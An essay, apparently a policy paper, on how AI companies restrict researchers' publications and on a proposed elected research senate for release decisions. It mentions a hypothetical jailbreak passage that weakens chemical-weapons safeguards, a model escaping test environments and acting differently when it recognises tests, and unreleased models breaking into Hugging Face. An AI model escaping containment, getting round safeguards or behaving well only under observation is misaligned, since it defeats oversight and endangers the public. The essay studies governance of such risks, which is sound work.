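Her case drew attention to Google's wider system for reviewing research. Earlier in 2020, Google had added a review of "sensitive topics" to its standard check for trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The topics included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendations to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not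 hide from the real challenges.

BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) described how Google's lawyers also edited a paper showing that people could extract training data from language models. Some caution was reasonable because leaking training data is a security problem, but demanding a gentler tone does not help prevent attackers from extracting the data.

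More than 1,600 Google employees eventually signed the letter demanding research integrity and academic freedom. Google responded mostly with promises about procedure, none of which gave authors the right to publish over the company's objection. In February 2021 Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's departure and announced a streamlined publication process, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). He admitted to staff that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked a research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that the new procedures would arrive before July.

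On the day of Dean's apology, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. The company said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies, Fortune (2021) reported. A staff group then asked academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited, according to VentureBeat. Such a boycott would pressure companies that want the prestige of publishing, but would also punish researchers who had fought company lawyers and kept most of a paper intact.

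### DeepMind's tighter review

By 2025 Google was more worried about competitors. In April the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made its research harder to publish, citing seven of its current and former scientists (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). Some papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered strategically sensitive had to wait six months. Researchers also needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

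A six-month wait is longer than most universities would allow a sponsor, but it is a recognisable way to protect a trade secret. Other reported decisions are harder to defend. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding poor results protects the company's reputation, but outsiders can't tell whether it withheld the work on OpenAI's models as a courtesy, as a security precaution or to avoid retaliation.

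DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research. The company publishes a lot, and the reports do not show how many papers it refused.

Published papers are only indirect evidence of whether researchers can publish freely. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six universities. It found that the companies' work concentrated increasingly on questions that arise before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. This could be because companies discouraged studies of the harm their products do in use, or because their researchers found alignment more interesting. Published papers can't show which, since papers that a company blocked are missing from the data just like papers that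 nobody wrote.

DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported data from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, but it also coincided with huge pay offers from rivals and a shift towards commercial products. More than a third of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Meta or OpenAI, and probably few of them chose OpenAI for its openness about research.

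### Tom Cunningham and OpenAI's economists

Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and later joined METR. In December WIRED reported that his farewell message described OpenAI's economic research team as torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about job losses and preferred to publish good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

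OpenAI denied suppressing anything. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as "an actor in the world" it was expected to take responsibility for outcomes.

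Kwon's argument resembles Dean's complaint about Gebru's paper. Both executives wanted research on a problem to come with something the company could do about it. This is a bad test for publication, though it may be a sensible way to run a company, because the most important findings may be about problems nobody can yet solve. A university economist can publish a forecast of mass unemployment without proposing a remedy.

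Trade secrets could justify withholding some of OpenAI's data on how customers use its products, but estimates of job losses are not dangerous in the way instructions for making a weapon are. The economists' place in the company is therefore a fair reason for suspicion. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a specialist in political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane may never have blocked a paper, but economists who know he oversees their work might decide not to write one.

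Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had raised a related problem when he left in October 2024. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. According to Fortune (2024), he also warned at the time that competition gives AI companies reasons to cut corners on safety.

Since then OpenAI has brought in part-time "economists in residence", who lead their own work and keep their university posts. Someone with a professorship to return to can leave over a dispute about a paper much more easily than Cunningham's former colleagues can.

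### What companies allow now

Companies give researchers more freedom to share opinions than to publish evidence. The loose rules that Curi described cover posts on X, but a paper still needs approval. OpenAI's September 2026 framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour gives individual researchers no right to publish their own findings. Nolan's article suggests that DeepMind's tighter review was still in place in August 2026.

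No frontier developer appears to have promised its researchers written reasons for a refusal, or an appeal to anyone outside management. Other restrictions are loosening slowly. Google says it has removed the lifetime ban on criticism from new DeepMind contracts and does not apply it to former staff (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). But one employee with an old contract said the clause was meant to intimidate people (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Outside evaluators have also had to bargain, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

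### Representatives who cannot report back

Members of the charter's research senate would see unreleased models and test results, and the company would insist that they keep these confidential. The AAUP's *Confidentiality and Faculty Representation in Academic Governance* (2013) tells professors not to agree to such confidentiality, except in personnel matters, because it is incompatible with shared governance.

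The statement grew partly out of one professor's experience chairing a committee on staff health insurance, which he described in Academe Blog's *The Nature of Faculty Representation* (2012). By then the AAUP was receiving more and more complaints about confidentiality agreements, mostly in budgeting, planning and searches for senior administrators. It reasoned that decisions in these areas affect all professors, so their representatives must be able to inform and consult their colleagues. Administrators on the same committee can report back to their bosses, so silencing only the professors gives more power to the side that already has more.

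Professors who refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement leave the faculty without a voice, and the administration may call them uncooperative. If they sign, the administration can announce that the faculty took part. AI researchers would face the same choice, except that they have already signed confidentiality agreements to get their jobs.

A release decision affects everybody at the company, so on the AAUP's reasoning a senate should consult researchers about it. But the AAUP makes an exception for personnel matters that could apply to part of the decision. The exception is meant to protect privacy, and it also reflects the idea that members of a tenure committee are meant to use their own judgement to apply standards the faculty has already set, not to speak for colleagues. A small committee that decides whether a safety test met an agreed standard does similar work. The senate could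 debate the standard openly within the company and leave the committee to apply it in private.

The AAUP also accepts lesser degrees of secrecy if someone justifies each one separately. A representative who has seen privileged information can tell colleagues that it strongly influenced a decision, without revealing what it was. An AI company could accept that. It could also let senators talk to other researchers who already have access to the same material, since keeping something from the public does not require keeping it from them. But the company could not accept the AAUP's main demand, that nobody should have to promise secrecy in advance.

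### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors and handles security information and companies' trade secrets. It has had formal procedures for technical dissent since about 1980. An engineer asked to approve a document can file a "non-concurrence". Managers must answer it in writing, and the person who signs the document receives the objection with it.

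An NRC engineer who disagrees with a position the agency has already taken can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel, usually of three people, studies it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. One panel member comes from a list the engineer proposes. The engineer can appeal the decision to the agency's top career official. When the case is over, the engineer can ask the NRC to publish the file with anything sensitive removed.

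Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut down until its owner showed that it was safe. He lost before the panel and again on appeal in 2014, but specialists had to answer his argument in writing, and outsiders could read the answer.

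Joram Hopenfeld got a better result but waited longer for it. In 1991 he raised concerns about cracked steam generator tubes. Ten years later, a group of the NRC's expert advisers found that several of his concerns had merit, and the agency added them to its research plans. An AI model would have been obsolete for most of that time, so a company that copied the procedure would need to finish it in weeks.

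The procedures have not removed the fear of retaliation. In a 2018 internal study, some NRC employees said that dissenting had hurt their appraisals or careers. Secrecy can make this fear worse. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, warned the agency's chair that a dam failure could flood a nuclear plant in South Carolina, in a letter that he copied to congressional staff. The NRC had been withholding much of the information in the letter on security grounds. Its inspector general investigated him and referred the case to prosecutors, who declined to charge him.

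### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have been able to object to foreign policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel since 1971. Under the department's rules, an employee sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, which gives it to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The staff should acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid retaliation, but there is no panel or appeal. The messages are supposed to stay inside the government.

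Diplomats typically send only a handful of dissent messages a year, and the famous ones mostly failed. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by his staff against American silence over massacres by the Pakistani army. President Nixon did not change course, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy stayed the same. About 1,000 people signed a 2017 message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

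A message from the Kabul embassy in July 2021 may have had more effect. Embassy staff warned that the Afghan government could collapse quickly and urged a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, read the message and replied. The US government was by then speeding up flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, though it's unclear how much the message contributed. When a congressional committee later demanded to see it, the State Department resisted for months, arguing that diplomats would stop writing candidly if outsiders could read their dissent.

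That argument conflicts with the NRC's practice of publishing files when the author asks. The NRC's approach seems better for AI evaluators, because readers can check a technical objection against evidence. The Dissent Channel suits an employee who thinks the company's whole strategy is wrong, because a panel of engineers has no special authority to settle that question.

### A university that ran weapons laboratories

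The University of California's management of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed the country's nuclear weapons, is the closest thing to a test of academic freedom in secret work. The university managed Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952, alone until the mid-2000s and with partners since then. The laboratories' scientists worked for the university for decades, but generally had no tenure and did not belong to its Academic Senate. They could publish unclassified work after a review for secrets.

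Roy Woodruff ran weapons design at Livermore. In 1983 and 1984 he concluded that Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, was giving officials in Washington an exaggerated account of progress on an X-ray laser for missile defence. Woodruff drafted letters to correct it, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them. He resigned his post in 1985 and ended up in a much lesser job. He won a grievance he brought through the university in 1987 and returned to a senior role.

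Secrecy was no reason to stop those letters, because the officials were cleared to read them and had already read Teller's. An AI developer could adopt the rule that anyone who receives its confidential claims about a model's safety, such as a director, a regulator or an outside assessor, may also receive a researcher's objection to them. This would not give away the company's secrets, and the objection would reach the people who most need to know about it.

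The Academic Senate argued in public about whether the university should manage the laboratories at all. A senate committee in 1970 favoured keeping the role, but with changes. In 1989 the majority of another committee recommended phasing it out, partly because they believed secret weapons work did not belong in a university, and most professors who voted on it in 1990 agreed. The regents renewed the contracts anyway. In 2004, however, most professors who answered a senate survey wanted the university to compete to keep Los Alamos.

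So the professors were free to criticise the laboratories, but they mostly could not see the laboratories' secrets. The scientists who could see them had weaker protection, and research staff at an AI company would be in the same position as those scientists.

### How an appeal could work

Suppose a company says its safeguards block 98 per cent of requests for help with chemical weapons. A researcher sends the model 200 such requests, and it blocks 196. She then adds the same short passage to each request, and the model blocks only 118, or 59 per cent. She writes a paper that reports both figures, explains how the safeguards work and prints the passage.

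Under part (b), the company would have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps three weeks, and give a reason for each thing it wanted removed.

| Content | The company's objection | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The passage that defeats the safeguards | It would help people make weapons | Removed |
| The design of the safeguards | Trade secret | Described in general terms |
| The fall from 98 to 59 per cent | The result is premature and lacks context | Published after repairs or a deadline |
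| A comparison with the company's public claim | It is misleading | Published, with the company's reply |

The researcher accepts the first two changes and appeals the others to a panel of three. She chooses one member, the company chooses another, and those two agree on an outsider with no stake in the company. All three have clearance to read the whole paper and run the test themselves. They ask whether the disputed material would reveal a trade secret, weaken security or help someone cause serious harm, and whether a smaller cut would be enough. They can't uphold a cut because the work is "premature", but if they think the experiment is weak, they can say so in a note attached to the paper.

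Because the panel has repeated the test, the published version can report that three people with full access obtained the same result. This partly makes up for readers' inability to check the result themselves. The company keeps the complete paper, so it cannot later claim that the missing passage contained something else.

Even with the passage redacted, readers would learn that a short passage defeats the safeguards, which would encourage people to look for one. The panel could therefore hold the paper for up to 90 days while the company fixed the fault, then release it without the passage whether or not the fix was finished. The company's leaders could still overrule the panel, but they would have to give the board detailed written reasons, and the researcher could tell the public that they had overruled it.

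The procedure would work badly if the finding itself were dangerous. If a model had discovered a cheap new way to make a toxin, even an accurate title for the paper might reveal too much. The panel would have to uphold the refusal, and the researcher could then take the full paper only to the board and to government officials cleared to read it.

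## Would an elected body of researchers make better release decisions?

A model may already be on sale by the time a panel allows a researcher to publish her test results. Part (c) of the charter would act earlier, by giving an elected research senate authority over evaluation standards and the adequacy of safety evidence. The case for it depends on the senate judging that evidence better than executives do. No AI company seems to have tried such a senate, so evidence on this question has to come from universities and from the occasions when AI staff have acted together.

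### Faculty control and university performance

In *University Governance*, the economists McCormick and Meiners (1988) used a 1970 AAUP survey that asked colleges who controlled many different decisions. They found that institutions where professors controlled more decisions tended to perform worse academically, and they explained this in terms of property rights. A professor who votes for a bad investment bears only a fraction of the cost, may have left before the losses appear, and has no share in the university to sell if it prospers.

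This explanation applies less to AI researchers, who own shares, except where a decision mostly affects people outside the company.

In *Faculty Participation in University Governance and the Effects on University Performance* (2001), the economist William Brown separated academic decisions, such as what to teach, from administrative ones, such as how to spend money. He thought that combining them had hidden differences in how faculty control related to performance. Universities tended to perform better where professors had more control over academic decisions, and worse where they had more control over administrative ones.

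Brown's result supports the charter's boundary between safety evidence and commercial decisions. A senate limited to tests and evidence would do the kind of work professors seem to do well, while renting computing power is more like managing the university's budget.

The boundary between technical and commercial decisions would be harder to keep in a company. A professor who fails a student costs the university almost nothing, but a senate that finds the evidence inadequate in effect delays the launch. Executives would be tempted to call every dispute commercial and researchers to call it technical, so someone, probably the board, would have to decide.

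Gabriel Kaplan's *Do Governance Structures Matter?* (2004) used a 2001 survey and found little sign that colleges with different governance structures got different results. An essay from AGB, the association that represents trustees, quotes Kaplan's conclusion in another work that few administrators considered faculty participation a significant obstacle. The essay also cites a survey of college presidents in which unresponsive governance ranked between sixth and fourteenth among 17 common frustrations, depending on the type of college.

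*Specific investments, cognitive resources, and specialized nature of research production* (Degli Antoni, Fia and Sacconi, 2021) studied departments instead of whole universities. Questionnaires went to the heads of 835 departments at Italian public universities, and 38.7 per cent replied. Each head rated the influence of nine groups, including professors, administrative staff and students. Degli Antoni and colleagues used the ratings to sort the departments into six types, then compared their scores on a national index of publications that adjusts for each department's mix of disciplines.

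Departments with a dominant head scored lower than those where the head shared influence with full professors, an executive committee or the directors of degree courses. Departments where many groups had as much influence as the head, or where nobody clearly led, also did worse than those where a recognised head worked with a few representatives. A chief executive working with a senate that has one defined job would be closer to this more successful arrangement.

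None of these studies can show that sharing power caused the results. Able professors can find jobs elsewhere, so they may demand a say as a condition of staying, which would mean that good research leads to shared power. In the 1970 data, professors at struggling colleges may have gained power because their presidents were weak. Degli Antoni and colleagues admit that causation is hard to prove, but they argue that their theory is also consistent with productive researchers demanding shared power. That makes the theory difficult to test with a survey from a single year. Researchers would need to follow universities before and after they changed their rules.

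Academic performance is also a poor guide to whether a group of experts would notice a rare danger in time. Kezar and Eckel (2004), in *Meeting Today's Governance Challenges*, reviewed the research on university governance and found little recent work to guide decision-makers. They pointed out that universities had set up senates for routine matters, such as curriculum changes, and not for the quick, high-stakes decisions that releases often require. They also noted that universities which tried a more corporate style had suffered from lower morale and more conflict, so faster decision-making has drawbacks too.

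### When a vote helps

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to expect a group to judge better than its members. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

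| Chance that each member is right | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 per cent | 79 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 45 per cent | 35 per cent | 16 per cent |

A senate of 15 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time would be right more often than a chief executive who is right 75 per cent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each member's accuracy to 45 per cent, the senate would be wrong more often than right, and a larger senate would do even worse.

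Even unbiased members can make the same mistakes, because all 15 would normally read the same report from one team of testers. Suppose that half the time they all follow the report, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise they think for themselves. The majority is then right about 69 per cent of the time, so the company has lost half the benefit of voting. It could recover some of that benefit by holding a secret ballot before the first discussion, or by having another team run its own tests without seeing the original results.

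Releasing a dangerous model may be far worse than delaying a safe one, but a simple majority rule gives both mistakes equal weight, so the senate could require more votes for approval. In this example, each member votes to approve a safe model 60 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 40 per cent.

| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of approving a safe model |
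| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 15 | 21 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 9 of 15 | 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 10 of 15 | 3 per cent | 40 per cent |

Requiring ten votes would stop nearly all dangerous releases, but also most safe ones. Executives would probably respond by routinely overruling the senate.

### Shares and a common outlook

Researchers' shares in the company could easily bias them enough to make them right less than 50 per cent of the time. People who gain from a launch will probably lean towards approving it, which makes them more accurate about safe models and less accurate about dangerous ones. If each member is right 75 per cent of the time about safe models but 45 per cent about dangerous ones, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the safe models and 35 per cent of the dangerous ones. Such a senate could have an excellent record for years while the models were safe,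 and then approve a dangerous one.

Elections would not remove this bias, because the voters own shares too and may prefer candidates who are unlikely to cause delays. The company could reserve some seats for outsiders with no stake in it.

Researchers may also share an outlook that pushes them towards caution. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that OpenAI employees' political giving was closer to Anthropic's politics than to their own boss's. Campaign donors aren't typical, but this suggests that many researchers at rival companies think alike about regulation. A senate whose members were all unusually worried about AI would tend to hold back safe models, and they might not notice because they all agreed.

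Hansmann thought that employees' differing interests made it harder for them to decide together. But when people vote on what the evidence shows, some difference is useful, because people with different outlooks are less likely to make the same mistake. A senate drawn from several teams would argue more than a senate of safety researchers, but its majority would probably be right more often.

Experts can misjudge their own institutions, including universities. The AGB essay cites a survey in which only 16.5 per cent of chief academic officers thought academic rigour had declined on their own campus, while 72 per cent agreed that quality and rigour were real problems elsewhere. Many of them probably overrated their own universities.

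The model under test could mislead every senator at once. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned in September 2026 that models are getting better at noticing when someone is watching them, and "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). If a model behaves well only during tests, all the senators see the same reassuring result, and fifteen honest experts with no shares in the company could all be wrong. A better test might reveal the problem, but more votes would not.

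### What AI staff have done together

The largest collective action by an AI company's staff had little to do with safety evidence. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

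The letter showed that OpenAI's employees could defeat its board, but it is poor evidence of the employees' judgement. The board had told them almost nothing about its reasons for removing Altman. They signed where their colleagues could see, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Hundreds of signatures collected this way may be little more informative than a few independent opinions. The employees may still have been right. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, but employees could not have known that when they signed.

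The letter also strengthened a chief executive against the people whose job was to check him. A research senate with the same loyalties as the letter's signers might do the same.

AI staff collectively supported caution when they signed Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development. The signatories, about a third of them from OpenAI, publicly supported something that could reduce the value of their shares. But they did not ask any company to hold back a particular model. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, so the petition cannot show whether staff can make unwilling leaders change course.

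That September, Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing across the industry. President Trump called the idea a "HOAX". According to Wright, the companies have kept training more powerful models, though they could slow down without the government's permission.

The clearest case of staff changing an executive's plans concerned a political donation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quoted him as calling it "so much of a distraction". This suggests that staff had made the donation more trouble than it was worth, but not necessarily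 that they had persuaded him.

This pressure was also slow. About four months passed between the start of Lovely's account and the news of Brockman's retreat, but an evaluator with doubts about a model may have only a week or two.

The disputes of November 2026 were closer to what a research senate would handle. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some expected to find a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that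 they would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Outsiders cannot tell from anonymous sources whether most researchers share these fears or only a determined minority does. A secret ballot could settle that in a day. Directors would then know what their own experts believed, though the vote would not show that the majority was right.

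The debate also exposed a gap in part (c). Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A senate that voted only on public releases would have had no say before the break-in. The senate should therefore review the evidence before a company begins wide internal use of a new model. This would also leave more time to repeat a doubtful test before launch.

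### Whom researchers answer to

Some people in Washington already think researchers have too much influence. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies were inconsistent, sometimes opposing proposals and sometimes supporting them. A source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A more serious objection is that researchers answer to nobody outside the company. Voters could not remove a member of a research senate for making bad decisions about AI, as they can a politician.

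The public doesn't elect chief executives either, and at Anthropic even the public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. A senate would also be more accountable than the informal pressure that officials dislike, because it would have named members and a record of its reasons that an outside assessor or a regulator could read. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, for example, how many researchers opposed Brockman's donation or who spoke for them.

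The objection does limit what a senate should decide. Researchers are well placed to judge whether a test measures what it is supposed to, but they have no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept. Legislators or regulators have a better claim to set that limit, and until they set it, the company's board will have to do so and defend its decision in public.

### One release under three rules

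Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. Its policy forbids a release if the model escapes from a test environment in more than 1 per cent of attempts. Testers made 400 attempts and recorded two escapes, a rate of 0.5 per cent, so the model passed. An evaluator then finds signs that the model recognised 300 of the attempts as tests. Both escapes happened in the other 100, so the escape rate was 2 per cent when the model showed no sign of recognising a test.

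Two escapes are too few to settle the matter, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per cent. The evaluator wants to run 1,000 more attempts in a more realistic environment, which would take three weeks. A senate committee studies her evidence for two days and votes nine to six that the model has not met the standard. The chief executive expects the delay to cost $300 million and wants to release the model without it.

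If the senate can only advise, the chief executive can ignore its advice and release the model on time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in much the same position now. The chief executive owes the senate no explanation, and if the model later causes harm, it is clear who made the decision. But the company can also mislead a regulator by saying, truthfully, that it consulted its experts.

Under a reasoned override, the chief executive has to explain in writing why the company should rely on the 0.5 per cent figure. The chief executive might cite a rival's imminent launch, but that does not address the point about the 300 recognised tests, and the committee can tell the board so. If the chief executive has three days to write and the committee has two to reply, the dispute takes a week, and the model can still come out on schedule. A chief executive who struggles to write the explanation may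 order the test instead.

This rule lets executives overrule the senate too often, because the AAUP never defined an exceptional circumstance. A senate that is overruled every month is in effect an advisory committee. The company could publish the number of overrides each year and require a board vote on any after the second.

A veto would delay the model's release by at least three weeks, and longer if the committee then found another fault. The senators would come under heavy pressure, because nine people would have cost their colleagues and investors $300 million. Responsibility would also be harder to establish. If the senate approved a model that later did harm, the chief executive could blame the senators, who could blame the testers. Directors would remain legally responsible for the company but could not order a release.

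However, a veto can help even when the senate is biased, because both the chief executive and the senate must approve a model. Suppose the chief executive would approve 40 per cent of dangerous models. An unbiased senate that approves 21 per cent of them would reduce the proportion released to about 9 per cent. A senate biased by its shareholdings, which approves 65 per cent, would still reduce it to 26 per cent. This assumes that the chief executive and the senate make independent mistakes, and that neither becomes careless because the other is also checking. In practice they would read much of the same evidence, so the benefit would be smaller.

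| Rule | Delay | Disclosure | Responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | None | None required | The chief executive |
| Reasoned override | None if the exchange ends before the launch date, or about three weeks if the chief executive orders the test | The board and outside assessors receive both arguments, and the public learns that an override took place | The chief executive, and a board that knew about the objection |
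| Veto | At least three weeks | The board receives the senate's reasons | Divided between the senate and the chief executive |

Reasoned override seems the best rule for this dispute, because informed people could disagree about what two escapes mean. A veto makes more sense when the question is whether the company followed its policy. If the policy calls for 400 attempts and the testers made only 250, the committee can settle the question by checking the records rather than by a close vote, and the chief executive has no good reason to overrule the count.

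## Does shared authority survive pressure from governments and owners?

An executive who loses an argument with a research senate can try to abolish the senate. Since 2025, several state legislatures have done the equivalent at public universities by limiting professors to an advisory role. Those professors had managed much of academic life for decades, mostly under rules that a governing board had adopted and could withdraw.

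### What Texas changed

Texas went furthest with *S.B. No. 37*, which abolished every faculty senate at a public university on 1 September 2025 unless the university's board of regents had created or ratified it under new rules. The table compares these rules with the AAUP's recommendations.

| | AAUP | Texas since September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | Board, administration and faculty design the senate together | Only the board may create one |
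| Powers | Primary responsibility for academic matters, subject to reasoned override | Advice only, with no final authority on anything |
| Members | The faculty chooses its representatives | The president appoints one member from each college and the faculty elects the rest, up to 60 in all, unless the board decides otherwise |
| Officers | The faculty's own procedures | The president appoints them |
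| Removal | The faculty's own procedures | The president may remove a member on the provost's recommendation |
| Discipline of professors | A hearing before elected colleagues | Only the president, the provost or people they designate may take part in decisions |

The president's share of the seats depends on the size of the senate. At a university with 20 colleges, the president would appoint 20 of 40 senators if each college had two seats, or 20 of 60 if each had three. Appointed members can serve six one-year terms in a row, but elected members must leave for two years after a single two-year term, so the president's appointees will usually have more experience.

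The law also bars anyone from using shared governance to "obstruct, delay, or undermine necessary institutional reforms". A reasoned override works partly by delaying a decision until leaders have explained it. A Texas board can still choose to explain its decisions, but a senate can't require it to.

One of the changes may benefit academics without tenure, who are the majority in the United States. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) notes that faculty senators do not need tenure.

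After the Supreme Court's decision in *Minnesota State Board v. Knight*, professors had little chance of establishing a constitutional right to their old role. The legislature also gave its rules stronger enforcement than the AAUP's have ever had. An ombudsman appointed by the governor investigates complaints and can recommend that lawmakers bar a university from spending state money until it complies.

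### How two boards responded

When the University of Texas regents met on 21 August 2025, they let the system's faculty senates lapse and allowed campus presidents to set up advisory groups, which could not consist solely of former senators, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Texas Scorecard reported that Kevin Eltife, the board's chair, said "we're gonna go slow" in working out a permanent system. Lorenzo Sadun, a mathematician at the Austin campus, worried about the 25 committees that had done most of the work of the campus's old faculty council. One of them heard grievances and had helped to set up an ombudsman's office.

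The Tribune reported that Houston's regents kept their senates under revised bylaws, while the AAUP wrote that both boards had voted to abolish theirs. The University of Houston System's *89th Legislative Session and Next Steps* helps explain the disagreement. In it, the system told staff that the senate "in its current form" would end and that a council of elected and appointed members would replace it, with officers chosen by the president. Under the University of Houston's published bylaws, the council's presiding officer sits in the president's cabinet and reports to the regents at their regular meetings. Houston's professors therefore lost their independence but kept regular access to decision-makers.

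The University of Texas went further in May 2026, when its regents unanimously made the advisory status of faculty bodies formal policy and allowed presidents to close academic programmes without faculty review, Higher Ed Dive reported. Tenured professors previously had a right to take part in such reviews. A professor whose whole programme closes now has no appeal. One who loses an individual post must prove that it was arbitrary to cut their post rather than a colleague's in the same field, and the committee that hears the case only advises the president. Under the AAUP's rules, the university would have to prove its case.

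SB 37 did not require the change to programme closures. Eltife said the new rules were meant to modernise the old ones and make them easier to use. But the timing fits Masten's argument that tenure protects professors only while they have power over dismissals. An AI company that abolished its senate might also find it easier to weaken its protections against dismissal a few months later.

### Other states and a federal inquiry

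Other states have also limited the faculty's role, but none of the provisions the AAUP quotes from them goes as far as Texas in controlling who sits on a senate and who leads it. A 2025 Indiana law made the actions of faculty bodies "advisory only" and gave the governor sole power to appoint Indiana University's trustees. Ohio adopted a similar advisory-only rule for senates the same year. In Utah, a president may ask professors for their views "in the president's sole discretion". The AAUP opposes all three provisions.

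In July 2025 the Justice Department opened an investigation into the faculty senate of George Mason University in Virginia. The senate had passed a resolution defending the university's president, Gregory Washington, and its diversity programmes against accusations of discrimination. According to the AAUP, the department demanded drafts of the resolution, written communications among the senators who had drafted it, and their communications with Washington's office.

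George Mason's senate kept its powers, but its members learned that using those powers could lead investigators to seek their emails. A research senate would face the same risk, because its members would write frankly about a model's faults and a hostile official could demand those messages. The company could limit the damage by having senators record their findings and reasons formally and keep speculation out of email, though this would make it harder for them to discuss ideas they were unsure of.

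### The case for board control

Texas's leaders gave political reasons for SB 37. Governor Greg Abbott complained in 2025 that professors were promoting "woke agendas" and had too much say in hiring. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick recalled that the Austin faculty's representatives had said in 2021 that they did not answer to the legislature or the regents. He wrote that the new law proved them wrong, in a post quoted in *Democrats’ Texas Takeover Could Reshape Boards and More* (Quinn and Whitford, 2026). Brandon Creighton, the senator who wrote the law, also wanted degrees to be worth what students pay for them, according to *How Texas Tech’s Brandon Creighton reshaped higher education* (Priest, 2026). The law requires boards to consider the cost to students when they review required courses.

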